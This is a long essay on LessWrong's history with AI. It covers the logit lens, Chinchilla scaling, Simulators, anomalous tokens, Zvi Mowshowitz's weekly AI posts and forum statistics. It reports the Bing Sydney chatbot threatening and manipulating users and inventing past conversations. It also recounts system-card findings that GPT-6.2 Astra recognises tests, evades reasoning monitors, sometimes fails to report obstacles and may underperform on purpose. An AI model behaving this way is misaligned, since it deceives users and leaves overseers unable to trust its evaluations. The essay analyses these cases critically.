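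Gwern objected that Marcus and Davis had used AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on a modified GPT-3, to look for hard questions. When Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the questions that the game had got wrong, it answered half of them correctly. Marcus and Davis were looking for failures and Gwern was looking for successes, so neither set of examples shows how often GPT-3 would get an ordinary question right.

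Gwern's rule was that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A failure might come from a badly worded prompt, too little room for context, the way the model breaks up text, or bad luck in the random choice of words. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so five failures are weak evidence that it can't do the task. Some successes are weak evidence too. A working computer program is good evidence of ability, but a model can get about half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing.

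A model's probabilities can be much better evidence of a missing ability than a few wrong answers. When Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, a task where the answer is always 0 or 1, the model gave the two answers almost exactly equal probabilities no matter how many examples the prompt contained.

Nostalgebraist agreed that testing models with prompts underestimates their abilities. A mouse being tested on a maze gets food for reaching the end, but a language model is trained to continue text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is correct. If the text seems to come from a confused student, a plausible continuation is a wrong answer. He recommended training a model briefly on the task before judging it.

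He also described how comparing models with a single prompt can exaggerate the improvement from a small model to a large one, even while it underestimates both. Larger models are better at inferring the task from a prompt. If a small model could translate but failed to infer that the task was translation, and a large one succeeded, the tester would credit the large one with a new skill.

### The logit lens

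Later in 2020 Nostalgebraist tried a different kind of test, looking inside GPT-2 while it worked. He described it on LessWrong in *interpreting GPT*.

GPT-2 reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed list of 50,257. In the largest version, each token starts as a list of 1,600 numbers. The list passes through 48 layers, and each layer adjusts the numbers. After the last layer, GPT-2 compares the result with the stored list for every token by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. This gives each token a score, called a logit, which becomes a probability:

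probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens.

The logit lens applies this last step early. For instance, it can compare the 1,600 numbers after layer 12 directly with the stored lists, skipping the later layers. The result is the next token that GPT-2 would predict if it stopped there.

This often produced readable text, though there was no guarantee that it would. The first few layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right type, and later layers gave better guesses. After "aut" in the phrase "GPT-3, an autoregressive language model", the middle layers favored "oreceptor", and the later ones switched to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", and GPT-2's final prediction was a comma. The correct word was "billion". Nostalgebraist's explanation was that each layer adds to the numbers instead of replacing them,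 so they keep roughly the same meaning from layer to layer.

He first concluded that GPT-2 discarded the input token almost immediately. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested measuring the change from the input's side as well, because the result of his measure depends on the direction. When he did, the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,257, so the model had kept some trace of it. He added the new graphs to the post.

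Later researchers found that the method works badly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that on GPT-Neo it gave nothing sensible before layer 21. The researchers fixed this by training a small translator for each layer, which converts that layer's numbers into the form the final step uses. Many people still start with the original method. A teaching chapter by the Bau Lab, a university research group, calls it the first attempt of its kind and credits "an anonymous blog post".

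LessWrong members were still citing *interpreting GPT* in July 2026. One post from December 2025 describes training language models to explain another model's internal activity in words. Such tools, like the ones behind Anthropic's monitors, can describe this activity, while the logit lens shows only which token ranks highest at each layer, not why.

### Too much model, too little text

Nostalgebraist also explained other people's results, including DeepMind's 2022 finding that companies had been making their language models too big for the amount of text they used. DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that a company that doubles the number of parameters should also double the amount of text. It tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as its earlier model Gopher, and was trained on four times as much text. The computation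 needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by text, so the two models needed about the same amount, but Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

Nostalgebraist's post *chinchilla's wild implications* worked through DeepMind's formula for loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its size added 0.052 and its limited text added 0.251. Making Gopher infinitely large, with the same training text, would have lowered its loss by only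 0.052.

Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* found that DeepMind had fitted the formula poorly, and listed Nostalgebraist's post among the works that had relied on it. The table compares the penalties under DeepMind's original numbers and Epoch AI's new ones.

| Model | Size, original | Text, original | Size, corrected | Text, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
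| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.081 | 0.075 |

With the original numbers, Chinchilla's two penalties add up to slightly less than Gopher's penalty for limited text alone, so Chinchilla should beat a model of any size trained on Gopher's text. This is no longer true with the corrected numbers. But Gopher's penalty for limited text is still more than twice its penalty for limited size, so Nostalgebraist's main point holds.

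DeepMind's rule also covers only the cost of training. If millions of people will use a model, it can be cheaper overall to make it smaller than the rule recommends and train it for longer, because a smaller model costs less each time it runs. Developers have since found training material besides ordinary text, such as mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, so a shortage of text has limited progress less than the formula alone would suggest.

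### "Simulators"

By 2022 members had used language models for several years but had not agreed on what kind of thing the models were. That September Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who had used GPT-3 to write continuous text hundreds of pages long, proposed an answer in the essay *Simulators*.

Earlier writers had sorted future AIs into agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* explains that Janus thought GPT was none of these. Janus compared the network to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. The laws of physics govern a chess player but don't have the player's goal of winning. Likewise, a model can write both the detective and the murderer in a story, and neither character's goal is the model's own.

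Janus's view of GPT was hard to reconcile with the older argument that a machine with almost any goal would resist being turned off. Janus saw no reason to expect that GPT, even if its goal is to predict text, would try to make the world's text more predictable. In its basic training, GPT predicts text that already exists, and its predictions don't affect what text comes next, so it is never rewarded for influencing anything.

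Gwern said that people who use GPT for long enough start to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus thought this view assumed, without evidence, that there was an agent playing the roles.

Janus still thought language models could be dangerous, because a model that can predict any kind of character can produce a dangerous one, with whatever goals the prompt suggests. If Janus was right, people would have to ask which character a model was producing as well as what goals the model itself had. The question about character seemed more natural after February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved like a hostile character.

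The argument about incentives applies much less to current models. Companies train them to maintain one helpful character, and reinforcement learning rewards them for what their output achieves, which Janus said GPT's training did not do. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance grew during reinforcement learning, which shows that this later training can change a model in ways nobody intended.

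The idea of characters has lasted better. In June 2025 Nostalgebraist wrote about 17,000 words on the history of the helpful assistant character and what it means for alignment. Anthropic's 2026 finding that Claude behaved better after training on stories about well-behaved AIs fits the idea, though it doesn't establish that Claude is only a character.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who were in a training program for alignment researchers, found some tokens that GPT-3 couldn't repeat. They had been grouping tokens with similar lists of numbers and looking for the token nearest the center of each group. The same few strange tokens kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

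They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and it failed on a few thousand. They gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to repeat 374. Of these, 241 were ordinary word fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". When asked to repeat the other 133, GPT-3 said that it couldn't hear, replied "You are a banana", insulted the user, or spelled out unrelated words.

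OpenAI made its list of tokens with a program that finds the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, joins the pair into one token, and repeats this thousands of times. A long string can therefore get its own token if it appears often enough. Commenters on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* traced several of the names to a Reddit community where members count upward together, one number per comment, and a leaderboard listed the most active counters. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had used such pages to make the list but had left most of them out of the training text, so GPT-3 had tokens that almost never appeared in its training.

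Commenters corrected part of this. One pointed out that GPT-2 uses the same lists of numbers for reading and writing tokens, which puts its strange tokens in unusual positions for a reason that probably doesn't apply to GPT-3. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins reported further measurements of the tokens' positions. Another investigator later doubted that OpenAI had excluded most of these tokens from training. The broader explanation, that the tokens appeared too rarely in training, is still well supported, and researchers now look for "under-trained tokens" in new models. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, described tests of two Chinese models with a list of about 128,000 tokens. The models responded to the token " Nameeee" sometimes as if it were an emoji and sometimes as if it were a mathematical expression.

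Rumbelow and Watkins weren't the first to notice the problem. In a thread from the start of that February, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a user was already using the odd replies to tell models apart. But Rumbelow and Watkins tested every token and published the list, so other people could check it the same day. Amateurs are good at this kind of work because they have time to follow up something silly and need only one clear case to show that a failure exists. They are much less able to say how common the failure is, or to find its cause without access to the training data.

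### Should they have published?

Some people in the community thought this sort of work should stay private. MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default, and Conjecture, the alignment company where Janus wrote *Simulators*, adopted a policy in 2022 for keeping risky findings secret. They worried that explaining how a model works, or how to get more out of it, could also help companies build a stronger one. Others answered that the companies had far more staff and computers and would soon find the same things, and that safety researchers needed to know what models could do. Janus warned that underestimating models would become more dangerous as their untested abilities grew.

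In 2020, hobbyists found that GPT-3 could solve a simple math problem if the prompt led it through the steps, though it often failed when it had to answer at once. Gwern reported one example in which the prompt was a conversation with an anime character called Holo. The reasoning models behind much of the recent progress work in a similar way. This may be the best argument for keeping such findings secret, but if hobbyists could find the trick, professional researchers would probably have found it before long.

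Chinchilla differs because its finding came from hundreds of expensive training runs. One LessWrong commenter estimated that Google spent about $12 million training its PaLM model and wasted $9 million of it because DeepMind, then a sister company, hadn't shared the result in time. If that is roughly right, keeping such a finding secret can slow a competitor down. Nostalgebraist's post could hardly have helped competitors, since DeepMind had already published the result.

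The strange tokens helped people trying to break models more than people trying to improve them. One commenter on the original post still offered to help find money for Rumbelow and Watkins, writing that LessWrong needed many more people working out how things will break. By February 14, 2023, ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed.

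## Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly record of AI

In February 2023, a new Microsoft chatbot began insulting and threatening its users. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reports in a very long blog post, the first in a numbered weekly series on AI. Number 197 came out on December 3, 2026, so he has missed hardly any weeks in almost four years.

Mowshowitz had played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and then worked as a trader. During the pandemic he wrote a weekly roundup of Covid news on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and in early 2023 he started doing the same for AI. He copies his posts to LessWrong, where readers dispute and correct them.

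### Sydney

Most of Mowshowitz's *AI #1* (2023) is about the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, about two and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The chatbot often called itself Sydney, a leftover code name, and picked fights with users. When one asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and replied, "You have not been a good user." After finding that another user had posted its hidden instructions on Twitter, it told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." It told a third user that it remembered all their conversations, then made up summaries of chats from before he could have used it.

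The New York Times printed the whole transcript of its reporter's conversation with Sydney. He asked what Sydney's "shadow self" would be like, using Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality. Sydney wrote a list of destructive acts, including hacking computers and spreading propaganda, and then the message vanished. It refused to repeat the list, so he asked what might hypothetically satisfy its shadow self, and it wrote another. After some easy questions to calm it down, he asked for a secret. Sydney said it loved him, told him he wasn't happy in his marriage, and continued in this way until he ended the conversation.

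Mowshowitz was amused as well as alarmed. He thought that the reporter had used the same techniques on Sydney that reporters use on people, and that a language model will produce a dark side for anyone who asks for one. When the reporter asked for the names of junior employees on the project, Sydney gave long praise to Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, whose first names are common textbook placeholders.

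Sydney also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. Microsoft soon limited users to five messages in a conversation and fifty a day, and stopped the chatbot from discussing itself.

### What LessWrong made of it

Many of Mowshowitz's examples came from a LessWrong post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. Hubinger was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI had trained the chatbot. He raised the frightening possibility that it was built on a larger model than ChatGPT and that such behavior is harder to train out of larger models.

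Gwern, by contrast, guessed that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback because it had no time to collect the ratings. Microsoft could have trained the model quickly on sample dialogues instead. A model trained that way is likely to answer a hostile user with a hostile reply, which becomes part of the text it continues, so the conversation gets steadily worse. Sydney could also search the web, so once newspapers had written about its hostile replies, a question about Sydney would bring those stories into its prompt and make more such replies likely.

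Mowshowitz thought Gwern's account was probably right. Gwern later added a note to his comment under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, saying it had been confirmed that Sydney was GPT-4 without that training. If so, Hubinger was right about the larger model, but the episode is poor evidence that large models resist training, because Microsoft had left that training out.

Members also disagreed about whether the threats counted as misalignment. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that a model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without any internal computation that plans a killing. He would count a message as misaligned if it caused harm or if the model had shaped it to cause harm. Mowshowitz agreed that expressing a wish for power is very different from pursuing power. Wentworth's point holds for Sydney, which could do little except talk. It would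 be less reassuring about a model that can send emails and run programs, because such a model could do harm while acting out a hostile character.

One reader complained that the collection exaggerated the hostility, and guessed that Bing's most common fault was making up sources. Another replied that threatening customers was surely the more serious fault, which could be true even if it was less common.

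Other members were more frightened. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, which its author labeled mostly speculative, called the chatbot extremely intelligent and its personality suspicious. The author volunteered to panic in public because he had no status to lose. Holden Karnofsky, whose critique of Yudkowsky's institute had been popular on LessWrong, recommended Mowshowitz's list to his readers. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky answered "yes and no" to the question of whether Bing was a first sign of the dangers he had been writing about.

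Mowshowitz hoped the episode would work as a fire alarm, because Sydney was frightening but nearly harmless, and Microsoft could still switch it off. He also saw that it could backfire if companies added precautions that hid the next warning without fixing the cause, which would reassure everyone whose job depended on feeling safe.

### How he puts an issue together

*AI #1* has headings on useful things people had done with AI, on jobs, on scams and fake people, and on other news. Mowshowitz still uses these headings or similar ones. *AI #193*, from November 5, 2026, has thirty headings. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects everyday uses, "On Your Marks" covers benchmarks, and "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult" covers alignment. Because the headings stay much the same, a reader interested in how people talked about AI and jobs can read "They Took Our Jobs"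 in issue after issue and skip the rest.

Under each heading Mowshowitz quotes posts, mostly from X, and adds a sentence or a few paragraphs. In *AI #193* he asks why some companies get nothing out of AI. He quotes the head of the freight company Flexport, who had heard from a large European logistics firm that German workers' councils wouldn't let it use AI. Then he quotes an OpenAI employee who sometimes meets people from huge American companies where nobody uses coding agents. These posts are good evidence of what well-connected people were telling each other that week, but weak evidence of how many companies used AI.

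Mowshowitz usually makes clear how sure he is. In the first issue he wrote, "I am an amateur here the same way I am one everywhere else", and warned that he was publishing too fast to have experts check his drafts. He covers important model releases, papers and interviews in separate posts, which the weekly issue links to. The main stories in *AI #194* (2026), for instance, included a new Claude model and METR's finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, both of which he had already written about separately.

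### From decision trees to the Riemann hypothesis

In February 2023 Mowshowitz was impressed that Bing could follow a decision tree "if you hold its hand a little", though he had not been able to try it himself. He thought chat might be the future of search, but not until somebody dealt with the made-up facts. In one test, 7 of 15 answers about recent news contained errors.

He believed he knew some fairly easy ways to reduce these errors, but he refused to describe them. He reasoned that sharing them would speed up AI and make disaster more likely if they worked, and would be pointless if they didn't. MIRI and Conjecture had accepted the same argument for secrecy, but it would rule out almost any technical suggestion.

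Mowshowitz's expectations about ordinary work have held up well. He doubted Hanson's suggestion that most of the economic gains from this kind of AI had already arrived. He estimated that AI tools would already let him write code more than 20% faster, and had "very little doubt" that the advantage would grow. He expected websites to fight over chatbots that used their content without sending them visitors, and in 2026 he had a regular heading for copyright disputes. He was cheerful about jobs because he thought cheaper labor would let people hire help they couldn't afford before. By *AI #197* (2026), the joke under the heading "They Took Our Jobs" was that it might not be a great time to major in computer science.

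In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, published in July 2025, Mowshowitz was most struck by OpenAI's statement that it had used general methods and had not built the model for the Olympiad. This mattered because a specialized program might have been as narrow as the ones that play Go, while general methods that work on proofs may also work on other tasks.

OpenAI's unreleased Astra model solved ten major open problems in mathematics. "Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs," Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, recalling that people used to gloat about it. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computation at OpenAI's customer prices, or about $200 each.

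On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. It had taken advice on the release from a group at the Institute for Advanced Study, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the same total, which makes the success rate about 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which they considered normal for new mathematics. They put the average cost of a result very roughly between $100 and $1,000, in line with the earlier ten. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so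 outsiders can't check whether the others came from a single prompt.

On November 21, Mowshowitz mentioned a "claimed" proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and promised to look at it the next week. On November 26, in *AI #196* (2026), he wrote plainly that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved it.

The December 3 issue opens with cryptography. After new advances in codebreaking, American security agencies and a group of large technology companies had just urged everyone to switch quickly to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Mowshowitz told readers to upgrade. He also drew the lesson that AI would keep gaining abilities nobody had listed in advance, so people who promise that it will only ever do certain things are reasoning from a bad premise.

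### What changed in his views

In 2023 Mowshowitz thought AGI was less likely to arrive soon than most people who shared his fears did. If AI did take off, he expected a hard takeoff, in which humanity would lose control of the future in days or less once a system could improve itself. On November 19, 2026, he wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers, or even AIs able to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but added, "We also might not." Progress in the years between was too gradual to fit his definition of a hard takeoff. It doesn't fit his definition of a soft one either, because the world economy hasn't grown by the required 10% or more a year.

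His view of alignment has barely changed. In the first issue, he described human extinction as the default result of building a sufficiently capable AGI, and said preventing it would be extremely difficult. In December 2026 he wrote that we have "no reason to think we could align" a superintelligence. But he had also come to worry that if someone did align one, people might hand it control of the future because every alternative looked worse. Companies that promised not to do this had not explained what they would do instead, and he objected that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He thought it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a plan.

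Mowshowitz's mood improved. At Thanksgiving he was thankful that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed", and credited the growing number of people working to prevent disaster. He seems to have become more hopeful about people while remaining about as pessimistic about the technical problem. A single P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable, would hide that difference because it combines both judgments into one number.

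Mowshowitz wrote little about regulation in the first issue, and mostly treated it as an obstacle to progress. He doubted that AI would make housing, childcare or medicine much cheaper, because rules would limit its use there. He praised an American declaration on military AI as better than nothing, though it couldn't be enforced. By late 2026, "The Quest for Sane Regulations" was a regular heading, he was writing whole posts about slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and he called a new California report on AI excellent. He still wasn't fond of rules in general, as his story about the German workers' councils suggests. He wants people to be free to use existing AI, but he wants governments and companies to be much more careful about building something far more powerful.

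A reader of the first issue objected that delay would also kill people, since a controllable AI might cure aging. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Let's assume, very generously, that such an AI would end all those deaths at once. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. Another reader similarly argued that the answer depends entirely on how likely AI is to escape control. By that reasoning, someone who thinks the danger is tiny should hurry, but someone with Mowshowitz's views should not. Delay helps only if people use the extra time to make AI safer, however, which the first reader also pointed out and which is the better objection.

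### Reading a system card

A system card is a document in which a company describes a new model's abilities, dangers and safeguards. System cards are long and technical, and few people outside the field finish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, and Mowshowitz, who was on vacation, published his review four days later.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) goes through OpenAI's summary line by line. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI, making it the first publicly released OpenAI model with that rating. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting this. He thought the added monitoring was worth something, but did not expect it to be enough "if it mattered most". Scores on tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons were slightly lower at one level, and he wondered whether the model was holding back on purpose. He thought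 the models probably did not deserve the top rating, "Critical", for biology.

OpenAI reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz took this as bad news, because the same card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. A simple model makes his reasoning clearer. Suppose an AI recognizes a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves in a share m of the rest. The testers then see misbehavior at a rate of

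(1 − r) × m.

If they see 4% and the AI recognizes 20% of tests, m is 0.04 ÷ 0.8, or 5%. If a later model recognizes half of its tests and they still see 4%, m is 8%, which means the later model behaves worse than the earlier one when it thinks nobody is checking.

The argument holds only if r has risen, though, which is uncertain. Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6 Astra already recognized tests often, sometimes without mentioning it, so the newer model may only be mentioning it more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports that the models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. They more often failed to report obstacles they had run into, but extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent greatly reduced this. Mowshowitz describes the overall picture as "losing ground", which is a reasonable worry, but the scores don't establish it.

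Mowshowitz reacted most strongly to a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He had expected this but still wrote "holy hell". He accepted that monitors with access to both its reasoning and its actions could catch some sabotage or escape attempts for now. But he saw no sign that OpenAI had a plan to fix the problem, and he predicted that reading the model's reasoning would soon be of little use where it was needed most.

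### How accurate is he?

Mowshowitz quotes his sources at length, which makes him easy to check. He reproduced OpenAI's risk ratings correctly, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists the same ones. His quotation from Alexander Wei about the Olympiad matches Simon Willison's copy. He also reported that Anthropic had cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000, which he correctly described as a 99.6% drop. But his link for those numbers leads to somebody else's post on X, not to Anthropic.

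Mowshowitz's posts contain small errors. In *AI #1* he described a fall in Microsoft's share price from 272 to 258 as 4%, but it was 5%. He also wrote that one of Sydney's strange replies was to a request for a translation from Russian, but a reader pointed out that the user had asked for a translation from English into Ukrainian. Neither mistake affects his argument, and a handful of checks is too few to estimate an error rate for millions of words.

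A historian should worry more about what Mowshowitz chose to include. He reads what the people he follows on X are reading, so a subject that excites programmers in San Francisco is much more likely to appear than one that matters to nurses in Manila. He also has firm opinions about which news is important, and interests that he discloses. In 2023 he owned shares in Microsoft and Google, and by 2026 he was advising donors on where to give large sums, including through a program called Lightcone Commons.

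The pace also causes problems. In *AI #192* (2026), Mowshowitz told readers that Google's new Gemini model had largely overtaken his review of the previous one, which was two weeks old. On December 3 he was behind again and postponed several subjects. A post may also contain text written after its listed date, since he edited the first issue in response to comments after publishing it.

Mowshowitz's weekly posts record what seemed likely before anyone knew how it would turn out. Someone writing from memory in 2030 can't provide that, and will be tempted to make the story neater. On November 5, 2026, he reported that Anthropic had warned in a document for investors that AI might soon dramatically speed up its research. A week later, METR's estimate of the speedup was one of his main stories, and a week after that he wrote that superintelligent researchers might be a year away.

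### Mowshowitz and the trackers

METR and Epoch AI keep a different kind of record. For METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capabilities index, researchers try to ask each new model the same questions so that they can plot the results on one graph. They also explain what they couldn't measure. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* warns that the stronger version of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was available only through a website, where it tended to look up solutions it was supposed to find by itself. xAI suggested asking the ordinary version several times and taking the best answer as a rough substitute.

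Those graphs are a better starting point than Mowshowitz's issues for learning how fast AI improved between 2023 and 2026. He doesn't repeat a fixed test from issue to issue, and his standard for what is impressive has risen along with the models. But his issues cover events that no index recorded, such as a chatbot declaring its love to a reporter and the argument over what that meant.

A general impression can also sometimes reveal problems that a benchmark score doesn't show. Mowshowitz noted in November that GPT-6.2 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, but that early users were unenthusiastic. By December he had decided that Astra's "brain gets smart, but its head gets dumb", and he was still doing most of his own work with an older Claude model. Epoch AI had meanwhile graded both new models by hand on tasks from its own office, and Astra scored 17 points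 lower than Fable. Mowshowitz's verdict agrees with Epoch AI's, though he may have read theirs before reaching his own.

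## What post counts and member surveys show

Nearly two thirds of respondents to the LessWrong community's 2023 survey had never written a post, so the writers quoted so far may not be typical of the community. Post counts show what active writers chose to write about, and surveys reach some of the people who only read. Both can help test the common story that LessWrong changed from a forum about reasoning into one about AI.

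### The jump in 2022

AI was not always a popular subject on the site. In 2018 a longtime member found it strange that posts on AI alignment got so few comments compared with the old posts on decision theory, even though many more people must have been working on alignment by then.

In 2022 Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong team, counted posts by topic for *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*. The site has six core topic tags: rationality, AI, world modeling, world optimization, community and practical advice. In 2021 none appeared on more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply while the other topics held roughly steady, and the front page was often almost entirely about AI.

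Members therefore wrote about as much on other subjects as before, while adding many more posts about AI. This can quickly change the look of a site. If 30 of every 100 posts are about AI, and the AI posts triple while the rest stay the same, AI accounts for 90 of 160 posts, or 56%.

Arnold thought several things had happened at once. Yudkowsky had published "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin". Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out at about the same time. Programs that recruited and trained alignment researchers, such as SERI MATS and Refine, had also begun to produce full-time researchers.

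One commenter doubted that the new models mattered much, because people already working on alignment had expected AI to improve fast. An image generator would hardly have shocked Yudkowsky or Christiano. That is true of the veterans, but they probably didn't write most of the new posts. Another commenter looked at some recent AI posts and found that only about 15% of the authors were Alignment Forum members.

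A student supported the recruitment explanation with a personal example. After one post in four years, the student had written six on AI safety in six months, thanks to new funding and internships. The year's AI news had not changed the student's views much. Another commenter attributed the jump to effective altruism, whose conferences that February and March had been sending people to LessWrong to discuss AI. This commenter first thought Arnold's graph showed the jump starting before Yudkowsky's April post, then admitted misreading it. The causes came too close together to separate on a monthly graph.

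The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. One commenter counted only about 25% of posts over six months as being about AI. That is below 30%, a share no topic had exceeded in 2021. The two counts may have covered different months or used different standards for what is "about AI". Tags are also unreliable. One reader who had hidden everything tagged "AI" still saw AI posts that nobody had tagged, so Arnold's count may have been too low.

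### What readers wanted done about it

Arnold was not sure anything was wrong. If AI was the most important problem, perhaps it was fine for many people to write about it. But he worried that people with other interests would see the front page and leave. He also thought members had something to add on AI only because they had practiced careful reasoning, which was Yudkowsky's original argument for the site. One commenter who worked on AI risk and had not read most of the Sequences disagreed, and guessed that telling every alignment researcher to read them did more harm than good.

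Some readers were unhappy with the AI posts for reasons that post counts don't show. The posts gave one reader severe anxiety, and that reader had considered blocking the whole site. Another ignored nearly all AI posts because they seldom explained what earlier work they built on, so the reader couldn't tell at a glance whether an idea was new. A third thought the posts' semi-professional tone discouraged people from posting anything playful. But a member who had been there from the beginning came "pretty much just for the AI related content", and a newcomer who had moved from psychology to machine learning was delighted to find it.

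Several people asked why the AI posts couldn't all go to the Alignment Forum. Arnold answered that the Alignment Forum was meant for a selection of especially good work, and that moving posts would not change what members were thinking about.

The team instead tried to make the older material easier to find. Because the full Sequences run to about 400 posts, it selected enough of them for a newcomer to read in a weekend. It also limited the random picks from the archive to rationality and world modeling, and in January 2023 began promoting those two topics in the main list of posts.

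Readers could already adjust their own lists by adding karma to posts on a topic or subtracting it. One reader gave AI posts −25 and rationality posts +25. An AI post with 80 karma would then rank as if it had 55, below a rationality post of the same age with 35 karma, which would rank as if it had 60. Another suggestion was to multiply karma instead, but this would push down posts with negative karma on the topics a reader most wanted to see. If a reader multiplied karma for a favorite topic by 5, a post with −1 karma would drop to −5.

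In the 2023 survey, 452 people rated on a scale from 1 to 10 whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content". The median answer was 7, and 74% chose 6 or higher. However, people who had left the site over the AI posts were unlikely to take the survey. "AI content" was a common answer for both the best and the worst thing about LessWrong.

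### More visitors and more machine-written posts

Chatbots have since made the site's own numbers harder to interpret. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in the year before, but only about 65% more visits and page views, so the average user visited roughly 15% less often. Some newcomers came because a chatbot had recommended LessWrong as a good place to talk about AI. These recommendations seemed to bring in hundreds to thousands of people a day.

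Chatbots also wrote many of the submissions. Monthly rejections jumped in March 2025, and Lightcone Infrastructure blamed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o notorious for flattering its users. Presumably some of those users came away with an essay to post and the belief that they had made a discovery. The site's policy on AI-generated content covers how a post was written, not its subject. The moderators use software to detect AI-written text, but they still look through the submissions themselves so they don't miss a person who might become a good contributor. Redesigned tools cut the time this takes by about 40%.

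New material tripled in 2025 partly because essays had become easier to produce, so the increase is poor evidence that people had become more interested in AI or in LessWrong.

A single event can also change the count. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to attend Inkhaven, a month-long program at Lighthaven in which they published something every day. They wrote about 212 of that month's 748 posts on LessWrong, or 28%. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for everyone else's, and took 11 of the top 20 places. One reader compared the month's top posts with September's and was pleased by how much more varied November's subjects were.

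These are totals for all subjects, so they don't show whether AI's share has grown since 2022. Training programs for alignment researchers brought in authors who wrote about AI, while many who came through Inkhaven, a residency for bloggers, wrote about other things. This suggests that AI's share depends partly on whom such programs recruit.

### Who answered the surveys

Alexander started the member surveys in 2009, and other volunteers later took over. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) lists how many people answered each one. Screwtape is the pseudonym of a meetup organizer who has run the surveys since 2022. The table adds the 2024 survey.

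| 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 | 3,083 | about 300 | 61 | 186 | 558 | 279 |

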